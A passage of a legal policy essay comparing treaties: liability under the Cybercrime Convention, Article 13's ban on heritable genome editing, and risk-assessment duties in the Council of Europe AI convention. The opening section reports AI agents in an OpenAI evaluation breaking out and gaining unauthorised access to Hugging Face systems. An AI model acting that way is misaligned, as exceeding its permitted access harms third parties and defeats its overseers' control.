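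The people who ran the evaluation intended a test. In US law, a prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at OpenAI directed or suggested the hacking. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the US Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not be looking at a charge under the current federal hacking law.

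The answer could differ elsewhere, because the convention lets each state define intention. German courts, for example, can treat people as acting intentionally if they recognised that a result was possible and accepted it. A prosecutor there would look for evidence that an engineer had seen the danger of a break-in and carried on anyway. Such evidence becomes easier to find with each incident. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could say it had not known that its agents might behave like this. But a court would probably acquit if it required proof that the engineer knew these agents would break into this system, and not only that agents sometimes escape.

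A company can be liable under Article 12 if poor supervision by one of its leaders allowed someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. The treaty requires that offender to be a "natural person", so when the Council of Europe describes this as a failure to supervise "an employee or an agent", it means a human agent. If no human committed the offence, the company is not liable under this article, no matter how badly it supervised its software.

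The convention therefore does not oblige any state to treat the intrusion as a crime unless someone at OpenAI had the necessary intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate hearing how odd this is. If the published reports said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", he said, they would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession.

Civil law offers another route. On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which also covers someone who knowingly "causes" access without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on a state law, in force since January, barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The group must still show that OpenAI acted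 knowingly. It alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California brought its own case in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

States could also change their criminal law without amending the treaty, whose offences are only a minimum. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the US hacking law to the operators of AI agents. A legislature could instead punish recklessness, so that a company would commit an offence if it knew a test might escape and ran it without reasonable precautions. A state that did this alone would have trouble enforcing the law abroad. Countries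 often extradite people only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law, and the Cybercrime Convention does not require the other parties to criminalise recklessness.

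## A ban adopted before the technique works: the biomedicine convention

The Cybercrime Convention mostly criminalised things people had already done, but Article 13 of the biomedicine convention banned deliberate, heritable changes to human genes before anyone could make them. Scientists can now make such changes, so it is possible to see how the ban fared once the technique existed.

### Seven years of drafting

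Work on the convention began in June 1990, when Europe's justice ministers met in Istanbul and recommended looking into a framework convention on bioethics. Catherine Lalumière, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, had suggested the idea. A committee of experts set up a working party in March 1992 under Michael Abrams of the United Kingdom. The experts released a first version for public comment in July 1994 and finished the text in June 1996. The Committee of Ministers adopted it that November, and it opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997.

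The drafters' warning about the human species appears twice in their commentary, the second time in the passage on Article 13. Their "ultimate fear", according to the Council of Europe, was that someone would intentionally modify the genome, the complete set of human genetic material, to produce individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics. They were thinking of deliberate design more than of medical accidents, and the wording of the ban reflects this.

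The drafters knew they were banning a technique that did not yet work. Gene therapy on somatic cells, the body cells that play no part in reproduction, was still at the research stage. The drafters discussed therapy on germ cells (sperm, eggs and the cells that produce them) only hypothetically, using the words "were it possible". They added that it would not cure the patient who supplied the cells, because germ cells only pass on genetic information.

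### Article 13, phrase by phrase

Article 13 covers any "intervention seeking to modify the human genome". Genetic tests only read genes, so they fall under other articles. The drafters noted that Article 12, on predictive tests, does not stop doctors from checking an embryo for traits that would cause serious disease. Where national law allows it, a couple can have several embryos tested and choose one without the disease, but their doctor may not repair an affected embryo and implant it.

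The intervention must have "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes". A doctor may try to correct the gene behind a patient's blood disorder, but may not alter an athlete's genes to build extra muscle, because the drafters ruled out changes unrelated to a disease or ailment. This condition applies even when nobody will inherit the change.

Finally, the intervention is lawful only if "its aim is not to introduce any modification" that descendants would inherit. This rules out correcting a fatal mutation as well as choosing an eye colour, and the ban does not lapse once a technique becomes safe. Article 26 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997) lets states restrict some of the treaty's protections for purposes such as public health, but it does not allow restrictions on Article 13. A government therefore cannot justify heritable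 changes by arguing that they would reduce disease in the population.

### Planned changes and side effects

Chemotherapy and radiotherapy can damage the DNA in a patient's sperm or eggs, and a child conceived later could inherit the damage. The drafters explicitly left such treatments outside the ban, which depends on a treatment's aim. A ban based on effects would have forced doctors to refuse cancer treatment to anyone who might later have children, which is hard to reconcile with the priority the treaty gives to the individual. The aim test also reflects the drafters' fear that people would be deliberately designed.

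A ban that depends on the doctor's intention is less suited to the worry about the species, because an accidental mutation can harm descendants as much as a planned one. If the drafters had been concerned mainly with physical damage, they would have needed a rule about how much damage is tolerable.

A doctor can also easily describe an aim narrowly. A doctor who edits a one-cell embryo to spare the future child a disease could argue that the child is the patient and that the change in the child's own descendants is a side effect, as it is with chemotherapy. The comparison is weak, because chemotherapy would work just as well if it left the patient's sperm or eggs alone, while the doctor editing the embryo wants the change in every cell that grows from it, including those that will become sperm or eggs. The 1997 commentary ruled out modifying sperm or eggs for fertilisation, but that passage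 did not mention embryos.

### Dolly and the cloning protocol

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had taken the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a ewe's udder cell and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The Committee of Ministers had adopted the biomedicine convention three months earlier, and governments were about to sign it.

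Clinica's trade-press report on the signing, *Europe divided on bioethics convention*, described the treaty as effectively banning human cloning and quoted Article 13. Article 13 does not clearly support this, because it covers modifying a genome, and cloning copies one. The Council removed the doubt with an additional protocol banning human cloning, which opened for signature on 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after the announcement of Dolly the sheep.

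The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) refers to recent developments in the cloning of mammals. Article 1 bans any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and defines "identical" as sharing the same nuclear genes. This definition ensures that the ban covers human clones made the way Dolly the sheep was, which would not be perfect genetic copies because they would get a small amount of DNA from the egg's mitochondria.

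The protocol's drafters had evidence that was not available when Article 13 was written. Dolly's birth had shown that cloning a mammal was possible but dangerous, since the Roslin team had produced only one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. Anyone who tried the same with human eggs could expect many failed pregnancies.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, rejected reproductive cloning in a non-binding declaration in 1997, and in August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to take up a binding convention. Governments agreed in opposing the cloning of babies but not on whether scientists might clone embryos for research, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for another non-binding declaration. The Council of Europe had avoided this dispute in its protocol by leaving national law to define "human being". When the Netherlands signed the protocol, it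 declared that it understood the term to cover only people who have been born. The Netherlands has never ratified the protocol, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), which lists 24 states that have.

### CRISPR and the twins born in 2018

In 2012 scientists described how to use CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme guided by RNA, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Editing a human embryo soon became a practical possibility, and in 2015 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee agreed to examine the new techniques in light of the convention. De Sutter (2017), in *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, gave two reasons against using these techniques to start a pregnancy. Scientists did not yet consider them safe, and heritable editing would cross a line "viewed as ethically inviolable", an objection that would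 remain even if the techniques became safe.

De Sutter also predicted that heritable interventions would come "quite soon". In a later report for the same Assembly, *Heritable genome editing in human beings*, Schennach (2023) notes that this happened within about a year. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. Scientists and ethicists around the world condemned the experiment as premature. The enzyme can cut in unintended places, and an edit may appear in only some of the body's cells (mosaicism). In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

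China is not a party to the biomedicine convention, so Article 13 did not apply to the experiment. If a clinic in a party such as Spain had run it, the condition about purposes might well have allowed it, because protecting a child from HIV is a form of prevention. The article's only real obstacle would have been its ban on heritable changes.

The twins' births showed that someone would try heritable editing, but they have revealed little about the harm. Little independent information about the twins' health is public, and any children they have may not be born for decades, so the danger to the species that worried the drafters is as speculative as it was in 1996.

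### Mitochondrial donation in the United Kingdom

Some women carry faulty mitochondria that can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease in their children. In one form of mitochondrial donation, a doctor replaces the nuclear DNA in a donor's fertilised egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg. The child has nuclear DNA from the parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor. Only a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

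The British Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born through the procedure. The government had held that this was not genetic modification, because the nuclear DNA stayed the same.

It is unclear whether Article 13 would ban mitochondrial replacement. The article refers to the "genome" without limiting it to the nucleus, whereas the cloning protocol specifies nuclear genes, so a lawyer could argue that mitochondrial DNA counts. An opposing lawyer could reply that the doctors aim to produce a healthy child rather than an inherited change, although they know that any daughter will pass the change on to her children. A clinic could avoid inheritance by implanting only male embryos, but Article 14 forbids choosing a child's sex except to avoid a serious hereditary disease related to sex.

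The United Kingdom has never had to answer these questions because it is not a party to the convention, but parties may have to. The Council of Europe's *Preliminary Draft Agenda/Draft Order of Business* (2026) for the bioethics committee's June meeting lists a paper on legislation about nuclear transfer, the family of techniques behind both cloning and mitochondrial donation. The paper concerns Article 18, which prohibits creating human embryos for research.

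### The re-examination of 2020 to 2022

The bioethics committee began re-examining Article 13 in November 2020, under the convention's procedure for keeping it up to date. The Council's action plan had promised to analyse whether the article needed amending, but the committee set out, in words that Schennach quotes, to clarify it "without revising its wording".

In June 2021 the committee decided not to propose an amendment to Article 13. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) explains the decision in one sentence: taking into account the science and the ethical issues, the committee considered that "the conditions were not met". The committee did not specify these conditions, so a government that wants to reopen the question cannot tell what evidence would count.

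The committee agreed that parts of the article needed explaining, above all its effect on research. Read strictly, the article would stop scientists from editing embryos in the laboratory just to learn how they develop, because it permits editing only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Yet the 1997 commentary had allowed laboratory research on sperm and eggs not intended for procreation, if an ethics body or regulator approved it.

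The clarifications that the committee's successor adopted in June 2022 resolve most of this. Article 13 applies to research as well as treatment, but scientists may edit the genome to gain knowledge relevant to the permitted purposes, such as how a disease works. The approval rule covers embryos as well as sperm and eggs. Nobody may use embryos, sperm or eggs for procreation after an intervention that seeks to change the genome of descendants. In practice, scientists can work on edited embryos in the laboratory if national law permits it, but they cannot use them to start a pregnancy.

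The committee also tied "disease" to internationally accepted medical standards, giving the World Health Organization's classification of diseases as an example. The permitted purposes can therefore change when doctors revise their definitions, without an amendment to the treaty.

According to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*, the committee presented its clarifications to the Committee of Ministers on 27 September 2022. The clarifications are meant to complement the explanatory report and do not amend the treaty. They do not mention mitochondria, and they leave some doubt about research that has no connection with disease.

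### The Assembly and the committee since 2022

In November 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly went further than the committee had. Its recommendation, the Council of Europe's *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023), states that the ban should remain "even if and when the technology is considered safe and effective enough". The Assembly also urged member states to prohibit any pregnancy using embryos, germ cells or germ-cell precursors with intentionally edited nuclear DNA.

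The Assembly's demand is wider than Article 13 in one respect and narrower in another. Some researchers are exploring what Schennach calls "one-generation" editing, in which the treated child's descendants would not inherit the change. Such editing might satisfy the aim test in Article 13, but the Assembly's wording would ban it. Article 13 might cover mitochondrial donation, but the Assembly's wording does not, because the technique leaves the nuclear DNA unedited.

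The Committee of Ministers replied in September 2024. In the Council of Europe's *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2024), it urged member states that had not ratified the convention to do so as soon as possible. It only encouraged states to "take due account" of the Assembly's call for national bans.

The bioethics committee has since turned to other subjects. The Council of Europe's *Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine and Health (2026-2030)* (2025) schedules new reviews of the protocols on biomedical research and genetic testing, but not of Article 13. The committee will examine how existing human-rights rules can guide the governance of several technologies, including gene editing, and plans to help research ethics committees review gene-editing projects. It approved the actions for carrying out the plan in June 2026, and the Council of Europe's *9th meeting Report*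 (2026) records no discussion of Article 13. The next natural occasion to revisit the article is 2027, when the committee will review how states have ratified and applied the convention in its first 30 years.

### Whether the ban held a line or froze a judgement

Defenders of Article 13 can point to research done while it was in force. Schennach cites three 2020 studies in which CRISPR editing of human embryos caused large deletions and rearrangements of DNA. Under a more permissive rule, doctors might have discovered this damage in children. The ban did not stop somatic editing, which is now an approved treatment for sickle-cell disease. *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (Biopolitical Times, 2022), from an American group that campaigns against heritable editing, argues that the re-examination proves the ban is not out of date.

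It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved, because hardly anyone could have broken the ban in its first 15 years or so, and countries outside the convention mostly reached the same position by themselves. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and three colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it. The treaty's clearest contribution is to make the ban harder to reverse, since a party that wanted to allow heritable editing would have to leave the convention or persuade the others to amend it.

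Critics object to this rigidity. An international commission of the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society proposed in 2020 that countries might eventually allow heritable editing, once scientists could do it reliably. The first uses would be for couples who risk passing on a severe single-gene disease and have little or no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child. Schennach accepts that such couples exist, though they are very rare. Article 13 would bar them from using it however good the evidence became, because its drafters decided the question in 1996 without any evidence about the technique.

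Schennach argues that the Council should settle its position before anyone can call the technique safe. In this account, scientists had already moved from asking whether to edit to asking how, and from looking for "safe" methods to looking for "acceptable risks". If the objection to heritable editing is moral, this is a good reason to decide early, because better data cannot resolve it. But the moral case is strongest against designed children, and the condition about purposes already rules them out. The extra bar on heritable changes matters most for couples who want to avoid passing on a disease. In those cases, its defenders have to rely on other arguments, such as that descendants cannot consent, that unknown effects may appear generations later, or that the line between treatment and enhancement will not hold.

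Critics also blame the treaty for keeping out Germany and the United Kingdom, two of Europe's largest countries. Neither signed when the convention opened in 1997, Clinica reported, and nor did Switzerland, the only one of the three to have joined since. Britain thought the convention too strict, because British law lets scientists create embryos for research under licence, which Article 18 forbids. German critics thought it too lax, and objected especially to Article 17, which in exceptional cases allows research on people who cannot consent and will not benefit directly, though only at minimal risk. Both countries ban heritable editing in their own laws, and neither stayed out mainly because of the ban in Article 13.

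### Why an early ban was possible

The drafters banned a result, a change in the genome of descendants, and did not need to know which technique would produce it, so Article 13 covered CRISPR without amendment. Enforcement is also easier because every attempt has to end in a pregnancy, normally with the help of a fertility clinic. Regulators can therefore focus on clinics and leave most laboratory work alone. Lawmakers who wanted to ban a dangerous kind of general-purpose AI would need to find a similarly clear step to regulate. The AI convention obliges states only to assess whether certain uses call for a ban or moratorium.

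In 1997 no clinic sold heritable editing and no patient depended on it. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease had alternatives, such as embryo testing or donated eggs or sperm, so the ban required little sacrifice. Governments were much less willing to give up existing medical practices. Several entered reservations to keep their own rules on taking bone marrow from children for relatives, but none of the reservations listed in the Dutch government's treaty database under *Convention for the protection of human rights and dignity* concerns the ban in Article 13. An industry may yet emerge. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing, and a ban proposed today would face opposition from investors and hopeful parents.

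The drafters also had wide moral agreement behind them, and it has lasted. UNESCO's members unanimously adopted their 1997 declaration, which treats the genome as the heritage of humanity. Japan, which is not a party to the convention, has recently introduced penalties for using genome editing in reproduction, according to Gènéthique's *Le Japon instaure des sanctions en cas d’utilisation de l’édition du génome* (2026). But the agreement was about which children people may create and did not extend to embryo research, which the drafters mostly left to national law. They insisted on one common rule for that research, a ban on creating embryos for it, and this kept the United Kingdom from joining.

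## A duty to assess and manage risk: the AI convention

The AI convention, mainly through Article 16, requires each state to keep looking for risks and to deal with the ones it finds. Its drafters imposed this duty because they also had to provide for what the Council of Europe called challenges "not yet foreseeable at the time of drafting". Article 13 of the biomedicine convention, by contrast, bans a result that its drafters could describe.

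### From the expert paper to the final text

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up an expert committee, CAHAI, to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In its December 2020 study, CAHAI saw three advantages in a framework convention: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be readier to join a looser treaty, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation (summarised in Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the first has much to do with uncertainty about the technology.

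CAHAI adopted its final paper in December 2021. The experts wanted one binding treaty for all sectors. According to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, they also suggested a full or partial moratorium or ban on systems that present an "unacceptable risk", and they singled out the use of biometrics to identify or categorise people.

A new committee, the CAI, took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. In the first draft, from June of that year, the Council of Europe (2022) listed possible harms, including unrestricted mass surveillance, electoral interference and a general weakening of human agency. Stoyanova reports that this draft sorted AI systems by level of risk. Some would have faced extra duties, some a ban if nothing else could reduce the risk, and some an outright ban. The next draft, dated January 2023, dropped the levels. Outsiders cannot document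 why, because states' positions in the negotiations are confidential. When Stoyanova asked for them in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that they were not publicly accessible.

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated alongside the European Union and 11 states from outside Europe, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Mexico. China, India and Russia did not take part. About 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved, finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission delayed the talks until it had a mandate from EU governments, in November 2022, so serious bargaining began only in spring 2023.

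American and European officials each had a reason to accept loose wording. The Americans had no general AI law at home and favoured high-level principles. The Europeans knew that the EU's own AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly, would apply in their countries whatever the treaty required. Companies such as Meta and Microsoft sent people to the plenary meetings, but industry attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft showed that the treaty would impose no direct obligations on companies. The CAI finished the text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

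### What counts as an AI system

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) proposed its own definition of an AI system. The definition covered any algorithmic system that used statistical or other mathematical methods and either generated content or assisted or replaced human decision-making, which was broad enough that it might have included an ordinary spreadsheet. The draft also let a conference of the parties interpret the definition in line with later technology.

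In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and the convention's drafters adopted it almost at once. Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based one that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, which could be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content. Because the system must infer, the definition excludes a program that refuses housing benefit to anyone earning over €2,000 a month, which only applies a rule that an official wrote. It does cover a program that has learned from old files to predict which applicants are lying.

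The drafters chose this wording partly because other governments already used it and partly because they wanted it to stay valid as the technology changed. It names no technique, so it should cover whatever replaces today's neural networks. States may make the definition more precise in their own law but may not narrow it. The final treaty omits the clause about interpreting the definition, although the parties can still make non-binding recommendations on what the treaty's terms mean.

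### The whole life of a system

The July draft referred to the "design, development, use and decommissioning" of AI systems. By December the negotiators had replaced this in most articles with "activities within the lifecycle". The Council of Europe gives eight examples of such activities: planning and design, collecting and processing data, development, testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The drafters left the list open because the stages depend on the technology and may change.

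This breadth matters for risks that nobody foresaw at the start. If an agency buys a harmless system and later retrains it for another purpose, it cannot treat its original assessment as final, because the stages begin again when the system or its intended use changes substantially. However, the treaty excludes national defence, lets states exclude national security, and exempts much research on systems not yet available for use.

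### "Graduated and differentiated" measures

Article 1(2) requires a state's measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of adverse impacts. A state should demand more where the risk is greater, and may treat AI in a hospital differently from AI in a video game. It has to begin by assessing the risks in a given context.

Under the commentary, states may choose the form of the measures. A state may pass legislation, issue guidance, rely on court decisions or encourage agreements within an industry. It may write rules specifically for AI or use general laws, such as those against discrimination.

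The EU's AI Act, by contrast, assigns systems to risk categories and attaches fixed duties to each. Stoyanova warns against assuming that the treaty is therefore weaker. Under the Act, a system used in a sensitive area such as asylum can fall outside the "high-risk" category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Officials and companies can argue at length about what that phrase means. The treaty has no such categories, so its duties apply to the asylum system from the start. But those duties will achieve little if the state may decide that they require almost nothing.

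### The elements of Article 16

Article 16(1) requires each state to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose, by considering "actual and potential impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The word "potential" extends this duty to speculative risks, as it does in Article 3.

The second paragraph describes what the measures must look like:

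- They take account of a system's context and intended use. The same face-recognition software poses different risks on a phone and at a protest.
- They take account of the severity and probability of potential impacts.
- They consider, where appropriate, the views of stakeholders, especially people whose rights are at stake.
- They apply repeatedly throughout the system's life.
- They include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts.
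- They include documentation of the risks, the impacts and the approach to managing them.
- They require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant modifications.

A state can carry out the assessment itself, by sorting systems into risk classes, or assign it to developers and operators. The state may limit their duties to certain categories of system and make allowances for small firms. Testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

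The third paragraph deals with harm that a state or company has already found. States must have measures that seek to ensure that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed". Whoever manages the risk should document these impacts and use them in later assessments. For example, if a hiring tool turns out to reject older applicants, that finding should shape the next round of testing.

Article 16 was among the last parts of the treaty to be settled. In the December 2023 draft, the whole article was in square brackets, which marked text the negotiators had not yet agreed, and its wording was still almost identical to the July version. Comparing the December draft with the final treaty shows that the negotiators made the changes below in the final three months.

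| Subject | Drafts of July and December 2023 | Final Article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing a risk | Severity, duration and reversibility | Severity and probability |
| People affected | Integrate the perspective of all relevant stakeholders | Consider their perspectives, where appropriate |
| Openness | Publish information on risk management, where appropriate | Document it |
| Countermeasures | Require sufficient preventive and mitigating measures | Seek to ensure that adverse impacts are adequately addressed |
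| Testing | Before first use, if appropriate | Before first use and after significant modification, where appropriate |
| Bans | Put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban | Assess the need for a moratorium or ban |

Most of these changes loosened the article, although the one on testing strengthened it. The change to how states weigh a risk matters most for dangers that nobody has seen. The drafts covered probability by referring back to the general article on risk, but they also put reversibility in the binding text. A government can often tell that a harm would be permanent even when it has no idea how likely it is, and it can use that knowledge to assess the risk. The commentary still calls duration and reversibility "very important", but a state that disregards them breaks no express term of Article 16.

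### Bans that each state decides on

The fourth paragraph is all that remains of the experts' proposal for bans. It requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The state therefore decides both whether a use is incompatible and whether it calls for a ban, a moratorium or something milder. The duty to assess arises only once the state has found a use incompatible, so a government that never did so would have nothing to assess. If a government declared emotion recognition in schools incompatible with children's rights and then did nothing at all, it would be in breach.

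The July draft was firmer, though it also banned nothing itself. It would have required every party to create a legal mechanism for imposing a ban, so a government that became alarmed would already have had the power to impose one. Under the final text, that government might first need a new law from its parliament.

The convention's paragraph on bans covers "uses" of AI, which suits face recognition or social scoring better than it suits a model that is dangerous because of what it can do. The Council of Europe adds that states should consider bans only for unacceptable risks, and should consider whether other measures could reduce the risk. It also recommends reviewing bans so that a state can lift them once the risk has fallen enough. Article 13 of the biomedicine convention has no such process for lifting a ban, so in this respect the AI convention is better suited to a danger that may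 turn out to be smaller than people feared.

### HUDERIA

Article 16 does not explain how to carry out an assessment. To provide a method, the Council of Europe worked with Britain's Alan Turing Institute to develop HUDERIA, which assesses the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The CAI published it in November 2024. It is voluntary, and a state can use it without joining the treaty.

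According to the OECD, HUDERIA consists of a general methodology and a more practical model with adaptable tools. Users first take a preliminary look at the system and analyse its risk factors. They then consult the people it may affect, assess the impacts in detail and plan how to reduce them, repeating the process as the system or its surroundings change. The Committee of Ministers has approved the tools for the early stage, called context-based risk analysis (COBRA), according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026). These tools help users collect information about a system's context, design and deployment.

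In the detailed assessment, users grade how severe and how probable each harm is. Severity depends on how grave the harm would be, how many people it would reach and whether it could be reversed, so HUDERIA restores the reversibility criterion that the negotiators took out of Article 16. These grades help an agency decide which problem to tackle first, but they help less with rare disasters, because "unlikely" fits odds of 1 in 100 and odds of 1 in 10,000 equally well.

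In June 2025 the Council ran a training session on HUDERIA for about 100 participants from 30 countries, Hoxtell reports. Hoxtell expects the method to make states' practice more consistent, but notes that its flexibility may have the opposite effect.

### A benefits system and a frontier model

Suppose a welfare agency uses a system trained on past cases to detect fraud, and suspends payment on every claim the system flags. The agency handles 100,000 claims a year. Auditors check a random sample of 1,000 and find 30 wrongful suspensions. That is an error rate of 3%, which suggests about 3,000 people are affected each year. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 2,000 and 4,000.

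The auditors also find that 250 of the 1,000 claimants were born abroad, and that 15 of the 30 errors affected them. Their error rate is 6%, compared with 2% for everyone else. The agency now knows it may be discriminating. It can have an official check each flag before payment stops. If the officials catch two-thirds of the mistakes, about 1,000 people a year will still wrongly lose money, and next year's audit will show whether that estimate was right.

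Article 16 fits this case well. The agency can identify, assess and reduce the risk, and monitor the result. Another government with the same data would reach similar figures, although it might disagree about how many errors are tolerable.

Now suppose a company plans to release a new general-purpose model, and some specialists fear that it could help someone start an epidemic that kills ten million people. The company's safety team puts the chance at 1 in 10,000. An outside group puts it at 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

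- at 1 in 10,000, 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths;
- at 1 in 100, 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths.

Experience does little to settle the disagreement. With a risk of 1 in 100 per release, the chance of releasing ten equally risky models without a disaster would be about 90%. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would be 99.9%. Ten releases without a disaster are therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimate. A statistician would need about 300 such releases to reject the higher estimate with the usual 95% confidence.

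A government might try to settle the matter by averaging the two probabilities. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which gives 50,500 expected deaths. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 1 in 1,000 and gives 10,000, about a fifth as many.

These differences affect what the government does. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk and cost €10 billion. It would prevent 500 expected deaths on the company's estimate, at €20 million each, and 50,000 on the outsiders' estimate, at €200,000 each. A government that normally spends up to €3 million to prevent a road death would reject the precaution if it used the company's estimate and insist on it if it used the outsiders'.

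The treaty does not specify whose estimate counts. Article 16 places the duty on the state, but a state may leave the assessment to the company. The state must consider the views of other stakeholders only "where appropriate", and no rule favours an independent estimate over the developer's own. The Council of Europe refers to a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria", but no article contains such criteria, and HUDERIA is optional. Nor does Article 16 adopt the precautionary principle or any other rule for cases where the probability is unknown. One government could accept the figure of 1 in 10,000, record it and allow the release, while a neighbouring government accepted the other figure and stopped it, and both could plausibly maintain that they had taken "due account" of severity and probability.

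### Whether a state could break these duties

Critics argue that the duties are too loose to breach. During the negotiations, groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that without enforceable rights the treaty might become a declaration of principles. They wanted explicit prohibitions and independent oversight. Stoyanova finds that successive drafts lowered the level of protection and criticises Article 16 for using "risks", "risks to human rights", "adverse impacts" and "actual and potential impacts" without explaining how they differ. A government accused of ignoring a risk could exploit that ambiguity.

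A party whose public bodies bought AI systems without any procedure for assessing, monitoring or documenting risks would clearly violate Article 16. A violation would be much harder to establish if the party had a poor procedure, because it could defend itself by citing any of the qualifiers "as appropriate", "due account" and "seek to ensure".

Defenders reply that states would not have agreed to the treaty without flexibility. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the CAI, argued that the rules had to be binding but leave states room to fit them to their own legal systems. Hoxtell reports that many EU governments thought broad participation more important than an ambitious text that few countries would join, and that the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain also pressed for flexibility. The vagueness may also have a legal use. Stoyanova suggests that the treaty's principles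 could guide courts in working out what existing human rights require of governments that use AI.

The reply is reasonably strong for risks like the one in the benefits system. Journalists, courts and opposition parties may be able to use the error rates that a state has to monitor and document, and a government that tolerates a 6% error rate for immigrants will have to defend it. For the frontier model, the documents would contain only an estimate, and critics could not show it was wrong until the disaster happened.

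It is also unclear how much the flexibility increased agreement. The United States signed, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. By October 2026, only the EU had ratified. Its member states gave up little by accepting loose duties, because the AI Act binds them anyway. People in countries without such a law have more to lose, since the treaty might be the only binding rule on AI that their government accepts.

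## How human-rights courts treat dangers that are uncertain

The AI convention lets each state decide how much to do about a danger that nobody can quantify. Most states that might join it already have a duty to protect life, and international judges have spent nearly thirty years working out what that duty requires when the science is unsettled.

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids state agents to kill without justification. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as also imposing a duty on states to take reasonable steps against dangers they did not create, such as a violent individual, a private factory or a mudslide. Lawyers call such duties positive obligations. They matter for technology because human-rights treaties bind states and not companies. People living beside a badly run private mine can bring a case to the Court against the government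 that failed to supervise it, but not against the mine's owner.

### What the authorities knew

Under the basic test, set out in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In that case, a London schoolteacher had become obsessed with a pupil, and in 1988 he shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs, but the Court found that they had not met the test. Because the test covers risks that officials ought to have known about, they cannot avoid responsibility simply by failing to look for them.

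A state can have a duty to protect people from a dangerous activity even if nobody has identified the likely victims in advance. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned of this danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must regulate such activities from licensing through to supervision, and must inform the people at risk. However, the Court was ruling on deaths that had already happened.

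### Nuclear reactors and a cyanide spill

The Court was much less receptive when no harm had yet occurred. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living within four or five kilometres of the Mühleberg nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its operating licence. The Swiss government dismissed their objections, and they could not appeal to a court. They complained under Article 6, which guarantees access to a court in disputes over a person's civil rights. By twelve votes to eight, the Court held that Article 6 did not apply, because the residents had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. It found the link between the licence and their physical safety too remote.

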